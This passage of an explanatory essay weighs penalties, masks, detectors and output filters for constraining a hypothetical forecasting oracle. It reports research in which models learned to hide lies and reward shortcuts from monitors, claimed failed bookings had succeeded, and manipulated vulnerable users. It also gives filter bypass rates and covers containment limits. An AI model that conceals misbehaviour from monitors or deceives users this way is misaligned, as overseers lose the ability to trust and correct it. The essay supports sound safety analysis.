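| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 17.32 |
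| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 17.37 |

The masked agents reached 40 on every map. Of the unmasked agents, only those with a penalty of 0.01 on the smallest map did as well, and none averaged more than 1 on the larger maps.

The penalties taught most agents to obey the rule. On the 16 × 16 map, agents with no penalty chose an empty square about 185 times per game, while those with a penalty almost never did. But the penalised agents harvested almost nothing. They had learned to avoid invalid moves without learning which valid moves were useful. On the 10 × 10 map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 took 1.57% of their training to find their first reward, about 30 times as long as the masked agents.

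An invalid move in this game achieves nothing, so these results don't show whether a penalty deters an agent that would gain from breaking the rules. In the break-even condition, g is never above zero, so an agent that played perfectly would have no reason to make invalid moves even without a penalty. The failures were all failures to learn. An oracle might gain a great deal from disallowed answers. But a language model already knows how to write "72", so it would not have to discover permitted answers by chance.

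Removing the mask shows an advantage of penalties. Without it, the masked agents' returns fell to between 17 and 34, and on the three larger maps they chose an empty square between 129 and 165 times per game. They had relied on the mask to enforce the rule. They still harvested far more than the penalised agents on those maps, but if an oracle's disallowed answers are dangerous, breaking the rule 150 times would matter more than a good score.

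### Why discouragement spreads

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why agents without masks learn slowly. An agent uses much of the same network to choose moves in different situations, so training that discourages a move where it is invalid also discourages it in situations the agent has not reached yet, where the move may be essential.

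They prove this for a simplified network with n possible moves that all start out equally likely. Suppose training has lowered a move's score by a total of K at a place where the move is valid, before the agent first reaches that place. The agent then chooses the move there with probability at most e^(−K)/n. With 43 moves and K = 5, that limit is about 0.00016, down from a probability of 0.023 before training.

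Experiments with larger networks found the same pattern. In the survival game Craftax, which has 43 moves, an agent can descend to the next floor only at certain places. Without a mask, the probability of choosing to descend where it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. Craftax imposes no penalty for invalid moves beyond a wasted turn, but that was enough to cause this drop.

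The final scores were much closer than in Huang and Ontañón's experiment. With the most capable of three network designs, masked agents scored 45.6 and unmasked agents 43.9. In a simpler version of the game, the same design scored slightly higher without a mask, 19.2 to 18.9. One likely reason is that these agents trained for a billion steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier study, so they had time to relearn the moves they had abandoned.

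Removing the mask did far more damage here, lowering the score from 45.6 to −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues reduced the agent's dependence on the mask by also training the network to predict which moves were valid. When those predictions replaced the true mask, the agent scored 43.2. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game but doesn't guarantee that every move is valid.

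Discouragement could spread in the same way in an oracle, with good or bad effects. An oracle that has learned not to ask for patient records could also stop asking for passwords. But an oracle could also become too reluctant to give a useful answer. Suppose the company penalises "I cannot tell" whenever the evidence supports a forecast, but wants that answer when the evidence is worthless. If training includes few cases of worthless evidence, the oracle may learn to give a number every time.

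### Smaller penalties and other ways to charge

A penalty can also be so large that an agent stops attempting the task. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) trained an attacker in a simulated computer network. Whenever the attacker chose an invalid move, the software made a random valid one instead. The attacker scored 283 if it kept the reward from the replacement move, 359 if it received no reward for that turn, and 0 if it received a penalty of 1.

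Giving a disallowed answer a reward of 0 might therefore work better than subtracting a large amount. But the drug company's accuracy scores run from −1 to 0, so a flagged answer given 0 would get the best possible score. The company could avoid this by first adding 1 to every accuracy score, which would make 0 the worst.

This milder deterrent would need a fairly good detector. An honest forecast of 72% would earn about 0.8 on average. A disallowed answer that earned the full 1 when undetected would earn a higher average reward than the honest forecast if the detector caught it less than about 20% of the time.

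Another option is to penalise the probability of breaking the rule without waiting for the system to break it. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) proposes this for a program that assigns jobs to machines. The method adds up the probabilities of all the invalid moves, multiplies the total by a constant and trains the program to reduce the result. The drug company could similarly add up the probabilities of its 101 permitted answers and penalise the remainder. It could not do this for a "no advice" rule, because nobody can add up the probabilities of every reply that contains advice.

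Lassoued and colleagues found that masking led to more stable learning and a higher final reward than replacing invalid moves with random valid ones. They chose not to test an ordinary reward penalty, partly because subtracting penalties from the reward would make the masked program look better than it was. This distortion does not explain Huang and Ontañón's results, because their returns evidently left the penalties out. On their largest map, agents with a penalty of 1 chose an empty square about 50 times per game but had a return of 0.

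The chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the case of an oracle, because it used language models that could write any text. Each prompt described a position and listed the allowed moves. A reply outside the list received a fixed penalty and ended the attempt. If the model failed to find the best move, the software removed from the list the moves the model had already tried and asked again. Because the list kept changing, the model had to learn to follow the list in each prompt rather than memorise which moves to avoid.

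A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more chess puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the shrinking lists. This shows that a penalty can be part of successful training when software can check every answer exactly. The experiment did not include a mask, so we can't tell from it whether a mask would have worked better.

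## Training an oracle against an imperfect detector

The penalty in the chess experiment worked because software could check every move against a list. But enforcing the drug company's rule against advice in explanations requires a detector that will sometimes be wrong.

Training on the detector's verdicts can teach the oracle either to stop giving advice or to give advice that the detector misses. The detector raises fewer alarms in both cases, so the company could easily conclude that the oracle has stopped giving advice when it hasn't.

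### What tips the balance

The detection rate matters most, and by the break-even condition it has to be high even for the answers that are hardest to catch.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when an AI agent benefits from hiding its cheating. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. Cheating counts as "concealed" if the detector catches it less often than open cheating, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

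Completing a task earns 1, and the penalty takes that reward away whenever the detector catches the agent cheating. Let d_O be the chance of catching open cheating and d_K the chance of catching concealed cheating. Cheating costs the agent k in effort, and concealing it costs a further c. On average, open cheating earns 1 − d_O − k and concealed cheating earns 1 − d_K − c − k, so concealment pays better if

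d_O − d_K > c.

Suppose the detector catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and that cheating and concealing it each have a cost of 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.05 on average, and concealed cheating earns 0.60. If honest work has a cost of 0.2, it earns 0.80 on a task the agent is sure it can solve and nothing on an impossible one. The agent therefore does best by working honestly unless it thinks the task has more than a 25% chance of being impossible, in which case concealed cheating earns more. To make concealed cheating unprofitable on impossible tasks, the detector would have to catch more than 90% of it.

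By analogy, an oracle would be most likely to hide disallowed answers when it has no good honest answer to give. A larger penalty could prevent this, but only if the detector flags hidden violations more often than honest answers. Until the penalty is large enough, raising it only increases the advantage of hidden violations over open ones.

Training can reinforce an evasive answer only after the oracle has produced one through exploration or seen an example. Rare evasions may take a long time to spread, so a penalty can appear to work and then fail. In Hochberg's model, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Concealed cheating that starts out a million times rarer than open cheating takes only twice as long to overtake it as concealed cheating that starts out a thousand times rarer.

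The deviation penalty, which has weight β, keeps the oracle close to its starting behaviour by penalising changes to the original answer probabilities. If an undetected disallowed answer earns g more reward than a permitted one, its odds grow by a factor of e^(g/β). Suppose the oracle initially gives such an answer one time in a million. The best policy gives one about 2% of the time if β is a tenth of g, and more than 99% of the time if β is a twentieth of g.

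### An experiment with lie detectors

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied all three factors. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

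The experiment simulates a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer lies they fail to notice, and expensive reviewers, who can recognise lies. The expensive reviewers label 5% of the examples, and the company uses those labels to train a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity. The detector then screens the other examples and sends any reply it flags to an expensive reviewer.

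A truthful reply gets a reward of 1, a lie that the detector catches gets −1, and a lie that it misses gets 2. Simulated reviewers choose between replies with probabilities that depend on these rewards, so they prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave used these preferences to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with two methods. In GRPO, the model explores by writing eight replies to each question and learning from their scores. In DPO, it learns from the fixed pairs of replies and never tries out its own. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

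| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, the original model lied in about 22% of its replies, typically because the background facts included an instruction to lie or because the lie was harmless.

The models trained with GRPO learned to tell lies that the detector missed. If a model lied without regard to the detector, and the detector caught a share p of its lies, its average reward would be 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p. That exceeds the reward of 1 for honesty only if p is below one third. Yet the models gave mostly deceptive replies at detection rates of up to about 70%, and the detector used in labelling flagged very few of their replies.

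DPO kept the share of lies under 25% at realistic detection rates. The share rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model trained on only one pair of replies per question can learn a general preference for lies, but has difficulty learning which lies the detector misses.

Penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of lies fell towards zero as the penalty increased, but about 90% of replies were undetected lies when the penalty was weak. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

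Cundy and Gleave conclude that this kind of training is safest if the detector catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant questions, the training method explores little, and the model stays close to an honest one. They also recommend using a separate monitor that isn't involved in the labelling to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

Raising the detection rate also raised the rate of false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies with one false alarm per thousand truthful replies, and about 91% with one per hundred. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over a tenth of truthful replies. In the main experiment, false alarms only wasted the expensive reviewers' time. In a variant with no review, each alarm automatically lowered the reward, and early results suggested that lying increased again once the detection rate passed 90%. One likely reason is that penalties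 on truthful replies gave away information about what the detector reacts to.

An automatic penalty on the drug company's oracle would resemble that variant. The company could have staff review each alarm, as in the main experiment, but the staff would not see advice the detector missed.

The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems, because the experiment used one dataset, simulated reviewers and models already trained to be honest. Larger models may have clearer internal signs of lying, which would help the detector, but they may also need fewer examples to learn to evade it. A more capable scoring model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. Cundy and Gleave also point out that developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak penalties for moving away from the original model, which may rule out one of the conditions for honesty.

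### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that its final answer does not. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to this reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

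*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of shortcuts rose in proportion to the shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

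In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though the rise in shortcuts could have had another cause. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

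The drug company faces the same choice if a program checks its oracle's private reasoning for signs of a plan to mislead. If detected signs also lower the oracle's reward, the oracle may learn to leave them out of its reasoning, and their absence will no longer be much reassurance.

### Vetoing conversations before training

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether designers can avoid this problem by throwing away flagged examples instead of penalising them. They used models that are weak by current standards, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds to earn approval from simulated users who asked for emotional support, travel bookings, advice about risky choices or political opinions.

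The model learned to manipulate users despite earlier safety training. In the booking task, the booking system failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the emotional support task, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would approve, even if they made up only 2% of users, while it treated the others properly. A company that sampled a few conversations could easily miss this.

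Williams and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, vetoed conversations stayed in the training data as examples of what not to do.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder for a judge to recognise as manipulation.

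A veto carries no penalty, and training still favours whatever the users like most among the conversations that the judge lets through. In the emotional support and political tasks, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

Common safety tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models' scores for flattery and toxic language often hardly changed. When Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data, the scores improved, but the harmful behaviour did not decrease much.

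Hochberg compares later experiments on other kinds of misbehaviour, some of them successful. In one, a classifier penalised cheating on coding tasks during training. The cheating was blatant and easy to detect, and penalising it prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour that otherwise followed. In another, a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalised plans to cheat. After limited training, the model was more capable and better behaved than one trained without the monitor, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent.

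### Should a filter's verdicts also train the oracle?

A company that filters finished answers already has a detector and could use each blocked answer as a training example. If the oracle learns to give fewer disallowed answers, the filter has fewer chances to miss one, and fewer readers are left without an answer.

Hochberg's analysis of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an earlier set of training experiments, offers some support for training against an imperfect detector. The models in those experiments earned reward for code that passed a visible test, and lost some if a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. Hochberg compared how often their code passed the visible test with how often it passed all the tests, including hidden ones. The two rates differed by more than 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 runs with the largest penalty.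 A large gap shows that code which passed the visible test often failed other tests, though it does not prove that the model cheated deliberately.

In 119 of the 266 runs with a penalty, the detector's average score was low enough to suggest that the model was honest, but 75 of those runs had a gap of more than 10 points. This happened partly because training had changed the internal activity that the detector read. When the detector read the same text through a frozen copy of the original model, it flagged 42 of the 75. It still missed the other 33, which only the hidden tests exposed. The cut-offs for a low score and a large gap were illustrative, so these counts do not estimate how often detectors fail in general.

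Training on the filter's verdicts could help or harm the drug company. Suppose the oracle writes 1,000 explanations, 100 of them contain advice, and the filter catches 90% of those. Suppose training then reduces the number with advice to 20.

| Per 1,000 explanations | Before training | After training, filter still catches 90% | After training, filter catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain advice | 100 | 20 | 20 |
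| Blocked by the filter | 90 | 18 | 8 |
| Advice reaches the reader | 10 | 2 | 12 |

In the last column, the oracle gives far less advice than before, but more of it reaches the reader. The filter's count of blocked answers would mislead the company, because a fall from 90 to 8 looks better than a fall from 90 to 18.

The company could find out what happened with a second filter that it keeps out of training. If that filter catches 90% of the remaining advice, it flags 18 explanations in both cases. The training filter agrees with it in the good case but flags only 8 in the bad one. In Hochberg's model, the expected difference between the shares that the two monitors flag is

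(d′_K − d_K) × κ,

where κ is the share of cases with concealed cheating, and d′_K and d_K are the chances that the separate monitor and the training monitor catch it. Here that is (0.9 − 0.4) × 2%, or 10 explanations in every 1,000.

The two filters may disagree simply because one raises more false alarms, so the company has to measure their error rates before comparing them. They may also agree because the oracle has learned answers that both miss. In one experiment that Hochberg cites, models trained against one detector also evaded some detectors they had not been trained against. A second filter is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as a review by people who know which decisions the explanation could affect.

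A filter can lose its independence even if the company keeps it out of the reward. If the company trains ten versions of its oracle and releases the one that the filter blocks least often, it may select the version that is best at getting past the filter. To find out whether the choice was good, it then needs a fresh check that it didn't use to make the selection.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system that includes detectors of internal activity, a reviewing model and human responders. According to Hochberg, examples that these monitors flag stay in training and keep their rewards, because OpenAI wants to avoid teaching its models to evade the monitors. As a result, training may reinforce the misbehaviour that the monitors found. OpenAI is separately expanding the graders that score how its models complete tasks. If those graders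 lower the reward for misbehaviour they detect, there is the usual risk that models learn to evade them.

Designers can also use the verdicts to find out why misbehaviour is rewarded, then remove the reward. In earlier work on monitoring, OpenAI found two ways of cheating that had spread to nearly all of a model's training tasks. Staff fixed the bugs that made the cheating possible, and the cheating rate fell sharply. In Hochberg's model, such a repair does not favour concealment, because cheating gets no reward whether or not the monitor catches it. But repairs depend on what the monitor finds, so cheating that it misses may still be rewarded.

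The drug company could do something similar by rewarding only the accuracy of the number, on practice questions where nobody acts on the explanation. Training would then reward neither giving advice nor hiding it. If the company also wanted to reward good explanations, it would need someone to judge them, and the oracle could learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. It would be safer to train with one judge and use a different one for the filter.

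## The external filter: a separate judge of each answer

An external filter reads each answer after the oracle has written it and decides whether to deliver it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a simple version. A judge J looks at the question q and the answer o, then returns 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The reader receives

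o if J(q, o) = 1, and o⁺ if J(q, o) = 0,

where o⁺ is a default answer that satisfies the judge. The drug company could use "no forecast available" as its default.

A filter can judge an answer only from the information its designers give it. The answer alone is enough to enforce a rule that every answer must be a whole percentage. A filter for advice also needs the question, and a filter for manipulation would ideally have details of who will read the answer and what they are about to decide.

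A filter blocks answers that the oracle has already produced, so a bug can let their text out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports such a bug, found while testing filters for Anthropic's Claude models, that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. A hard action space such as the 101 buttons avoids this risk because the oracle can't produce a disallowed answer in the first place.

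Unlike a penalty, a filter can leave the oracle's reward unchanged. If the oracle had a reason to manipulate its readers before the company added the filter, it still has that reason, and the filter only makes success less likely. (If the company trained the oracle on the filter's verdicts, they would act as a penalty, with the risks of training against an imperfect detector.)

### What happens after a rejection

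When the filter rejects an answer, the simplest option is to show nothing. The oracle can cause this on purpose by writing something the filter is sure to reject, so a missing answer is also a message it can send. This barely increases the number of bits an answer can carry, since there are 102 possible outcomes instead of 101, but it could still do harm if the investors treat a missing forecast as bad news.

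The system can also deliver a substitute, such as a default answer or a reply from a weaker model, but it needs to label the substitute. If the company replaced rejected answers with "50%" without saying so, the investors would mistake the number for a forecast. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar difficulty with Claude Fable 5, whose filters sent some prompts to a weaker model. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were evaluating.

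Another option is to let the oracle try again, which gives the reader an answer more often but gives a manipulative oracle more chances to get past the filter. The most cautious response is to halt the oracle until somebody has investigated. How disruptive this is depends on how often the filter wrongly rejects an answer.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the oracle gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are manipulative. The filter catches 95% of the manipulative answers and wrongly stops 2% of the rest.

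| | Delivered | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative answers | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Other answers | 970.2 | 19.8 | 990 |

On average, the filter lets through half a manipulative answer and blocks about 20 good ones. The manipulative share of the answers people read falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,940.

If a manipulative answer does harm H and losing a good answer does harm c, the filter is worth having when 9.5H > 19.8c, or when H is more than about twice c. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were manipulative, H would have to be more than about 21 times c.

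Halting the oracle after every rejection would be disruptive here, because the filter would stop it about once every 34 answers and two thirds of those halts would be false alarms. If 1 answer in 1,000 were manipulative, there would be about 21 false alarms for each correct rejection, and staff might well start approving rejected answers without reading them.

### Repeated attempts

Each manipulative answer has a 5% chance of passing this filter. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 manipulative answers passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

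The danger of letting an oracle try again therefore depends on how often it manipulates. The table compares an oracle that manipulates in 1% of its drafts with one that manipulates in every draft. For each, it lists the expected number of manipulative answers that reach the reader per 1,000 questions if the system asks for a new draft after each rejection.

| Drafts allowed per question | Oracle that manipulates in 1% of drafts | Oracle that manipulates in every draft |
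|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 143 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 642 |

Retries add little risk for the first oracle, because the new draft is nearly always harmless, and they recover most of the 20 good answers that the company would otherwise have lost to the filter. For the second oracle, retries undo most of the filter's protection.

The company may not know which kind of oracle it has, but it can learn something from the rejections. Suppose it allows one retry and halts the oracle if the filter also rejects the second draft. It would then wrongly halt an entirely honest oracle only once in 2,500 questions. The persistent manipulator would get an answer past the filter on the first question about 10% of the time, and the company would halt it the rest of the time. False halts would be more common in practice, because a question that produces one false alarm is likely to produce another.

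### When the oracle looks for answers that pass

A catch rate of 95% is an average over a set of test answers, and filters with the same average can behave differently. One filter might have a 5% chance of missing each manipulative answer. Another might always catch 19 of the 20 kinds of manipulation in the test and always miss the remaining kind. An oracle that found the missed kind would get past the second filter every time, reducing that filter's catch rate from 95% to zero.

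The average is therefore a good guide only while the oracle's answers resemble the test answers. They can stop resembling them if the oracle is trained on the filter's verdicts or if users keep rewording a question. A capable oracle might not need any feedback if it can predict the filter's verdicts, because it can then search for an answer the filter will pass before it writes anything. Predicting the verdicts would be easiest if the filter were a copy of the oracle, which is a good reason to use a different model as the filter.

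### Why use a filter at all?

The best argument for a filter is that it can enforce rules that no list can express, such as "no advice", without anyone having to understand the oracle. A penalty can enforce such rules too, but only if the oracle learns the intended rule from it. A filter judges the text of each answer, so the company can use one with an oracle whose motives are unknown, including one that somebody else trained. The company can also change the filter's rules without retraining the oracle.

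The filter also logs every rejection. If the oracle starts asking for patient records, the company can find the blocked requests and investigate. Only people with no say in funding the trial should read these requests, as with the oracle's private reasoning.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2012 that the smarter a safeguard is, the more a cleverer system can exploit it. An argument can't mislead a program that checks for digits, because the program doesn't interpret arguments. But a cleverly written answer might mislead a language model that can recognise subtle advice, just as it might mislead the investors. Designers can limit the damage by allowing the filter to return only "deliver" or "reject", although a misled filter can still deliver the bad answer. A simpler filter would be harder to mislead this way, but it would miss most of the subtle advice that the company wants to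 stop.

### How Anthropic's filters work

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of the filters it uses to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the design by Sharma and colleagues, the rules are a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes ways to acquire controlled chemicals.

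A language model writes example questions and answers for each category, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. Developers then use the examples to train classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. One classifier checks the user's question and another checks Claude's answer. Training on examples of permitted content keeps the classifiers from rejecting everything that mentions chemistry.

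After each token Claude writes, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. By then the user may have read the beginning. This is acceptable for long instructions, which are of little use when incomplete, but the first word of a forecast may be enough to cause harm. A filter for an oracle should therefore check the whole answer before releasing any of it.

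The 2025 system increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to reduce both.

They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, which was more reliable but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes suspicious cases to the large one, so its false alarms use some computing time but don't block anybody. If the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and passes on 10% of the traffic, the total is 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large one on everything.

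The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which multiplies the model's internal activity by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. Because the probe reuses computation the model has already done, it needs very little of its own. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the verdict in those cases is based on a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

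| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.050% of queries were flagged. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the share of wrongful refusals could be lower.

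Anthropic compares that figure with the 0.38% from 2025, but the new design probably explains only part of the drop. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with separate classifiers, it flagged 0.073%.

A probe also tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, so the two together work better than either alone. But the probe is less independent of the oracle, because it relies on the oracle's internal activity, which further training can change.

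### What the tests measured

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to get past the final version. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one serious failure, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is about a quarter of the old one, but it is based on a single failure, so the true rate could be several times higher.

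Test results for the version with a small and a large classifier depended heavily on who was searching for ways around it. Testers in the paid programme found no method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

All these tests concern misuse by users, and none tested whether a model could get its own manipulative answers past the filter. This matters for an oracle because a user who wants weapon instructions has to get the model to produce text that an expert would recognise as dangerous, while the oracle's "5%" looks like any other forecast even if it is manipulative. Sharma and colleagues suggest that designers could update the constitution to cover misaligned models, but someone would first have to describe manipulation well enough to generate examples of it.

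### Filters in use in 2026

Anthropic now relies on filters to decide who can use its strongest models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

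A filter can block many legitimate queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model, because otherwise it would have had to delay the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, asked experts to comment on the changes and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%, without retraining Fable itself.

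After the update, the filter still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development. A low average refusal rate can hide a loss like this. A filter that blocks only one query in 2,000 can still harm a drug company if most of the blocked queries come from that company.

Changing a filter to stop a newly discovered problem can also make it flag more harmless requests. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, then brought it back in July 2026 with a new classifier to block the technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks unknown ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*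 acknowledges that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its filters would continue to block some harmless uses.

After a rejection, the system switches Fable's users to a weaker model by default. If they turn this off, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message and try again. This helps people whose harmless question triggered a false alarm, but it also gives people with harmful requests another attempt. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic therefore charges for some requests that its filters block before Claude has written anything, but only in the categories with the fewest false alarms, such as biology. A charge per attempt would not deter an oracle, because the oracle doesn't pay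 it, but a limit on the number of attempts would still work.

### Is a perfect filter impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no program can perfectly contain a superintelligent AI. They define a function Harm(R, D), which determines whether running a program R on an input D will harm people. A second function, Control(R, D), allows the program to run if and only if it is harmless. Their proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

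1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
2. If T eventually finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful step. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it.
3. A perfect Harm function could therefore determine whether T finishes, for every possible T and I.
4. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. So there is no perfect Harm function.

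Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligent AI by assuming that it could run any program. One of them, Iyad Rahwan, describes a practical consequence in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. If the containment program never returned a result, people could not tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI.

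The proof depends on the words "if and only if", which require control to block everything harmful and allow everything harmless. A filter that only has to block everything harmful is easy to write, since it can reject every answer. A more useful filter can reject whatever it fails to verify as harmless within, say, one minute. It always returns a verdict, which removes Rahwan's problem. Given HaltHarm, it rejects the program if it cannot show that T runs forever. It will sometimes reject a harmless program, but it will never approve a harmful one as long as its verification method is sound.

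Melo and colleagues make essentially this reply. They also prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always give acceptable answers, but point out that designers can instead check each answer as it comes and replace any that the judge rejects. Checking a model in advance could mean testing every possible input, and a question of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. A filter has to check only the answers the model gives.

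The method works for any model that is certain to stop, which designers can ensure by limiting the length of its answers. It takes extra computing time, and the default answers can make the system less accurate. The guarantee covers only single answers, and two safe answers can combine into a dangerous message. Similarly, if software runs the model in a loop and acts on its output, the judge may approve each step without assessing their combined result.

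The main difficulty, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is defining the judge. They guarantee that every answer satisfies J. If J requires only "a whole percentage", the 5% answer that drives the company's investors away still passes.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers only need to check particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs and is easier to verify. CSER concedes that such a system could still be too complex to predict in practice.

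Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that current verification methods handle only very restricted programs, which would not help much with problems such as epidemics and climate change. They also accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that is small but never zero.

The theorem therefore shows only that a filter for arbitrary programs must make some kind of error, and designers can choose a filter that errs only by rejecting good answers. Such a filter lets no harmful answers through, but it may reject too many good ones. If the answers are explanations of a drug trial, it might reject nearly all of them, because nobody knows how to verify that a piece of ordinary English won't manipulate its reader.

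### The proof-checking oracle

Mathematical proofs are much easier to verify. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an oracle that uses this. The page is an unfinished dialogue in which Alice proposes ever tighter restrictions on an oracle and Bob finds fault with each.

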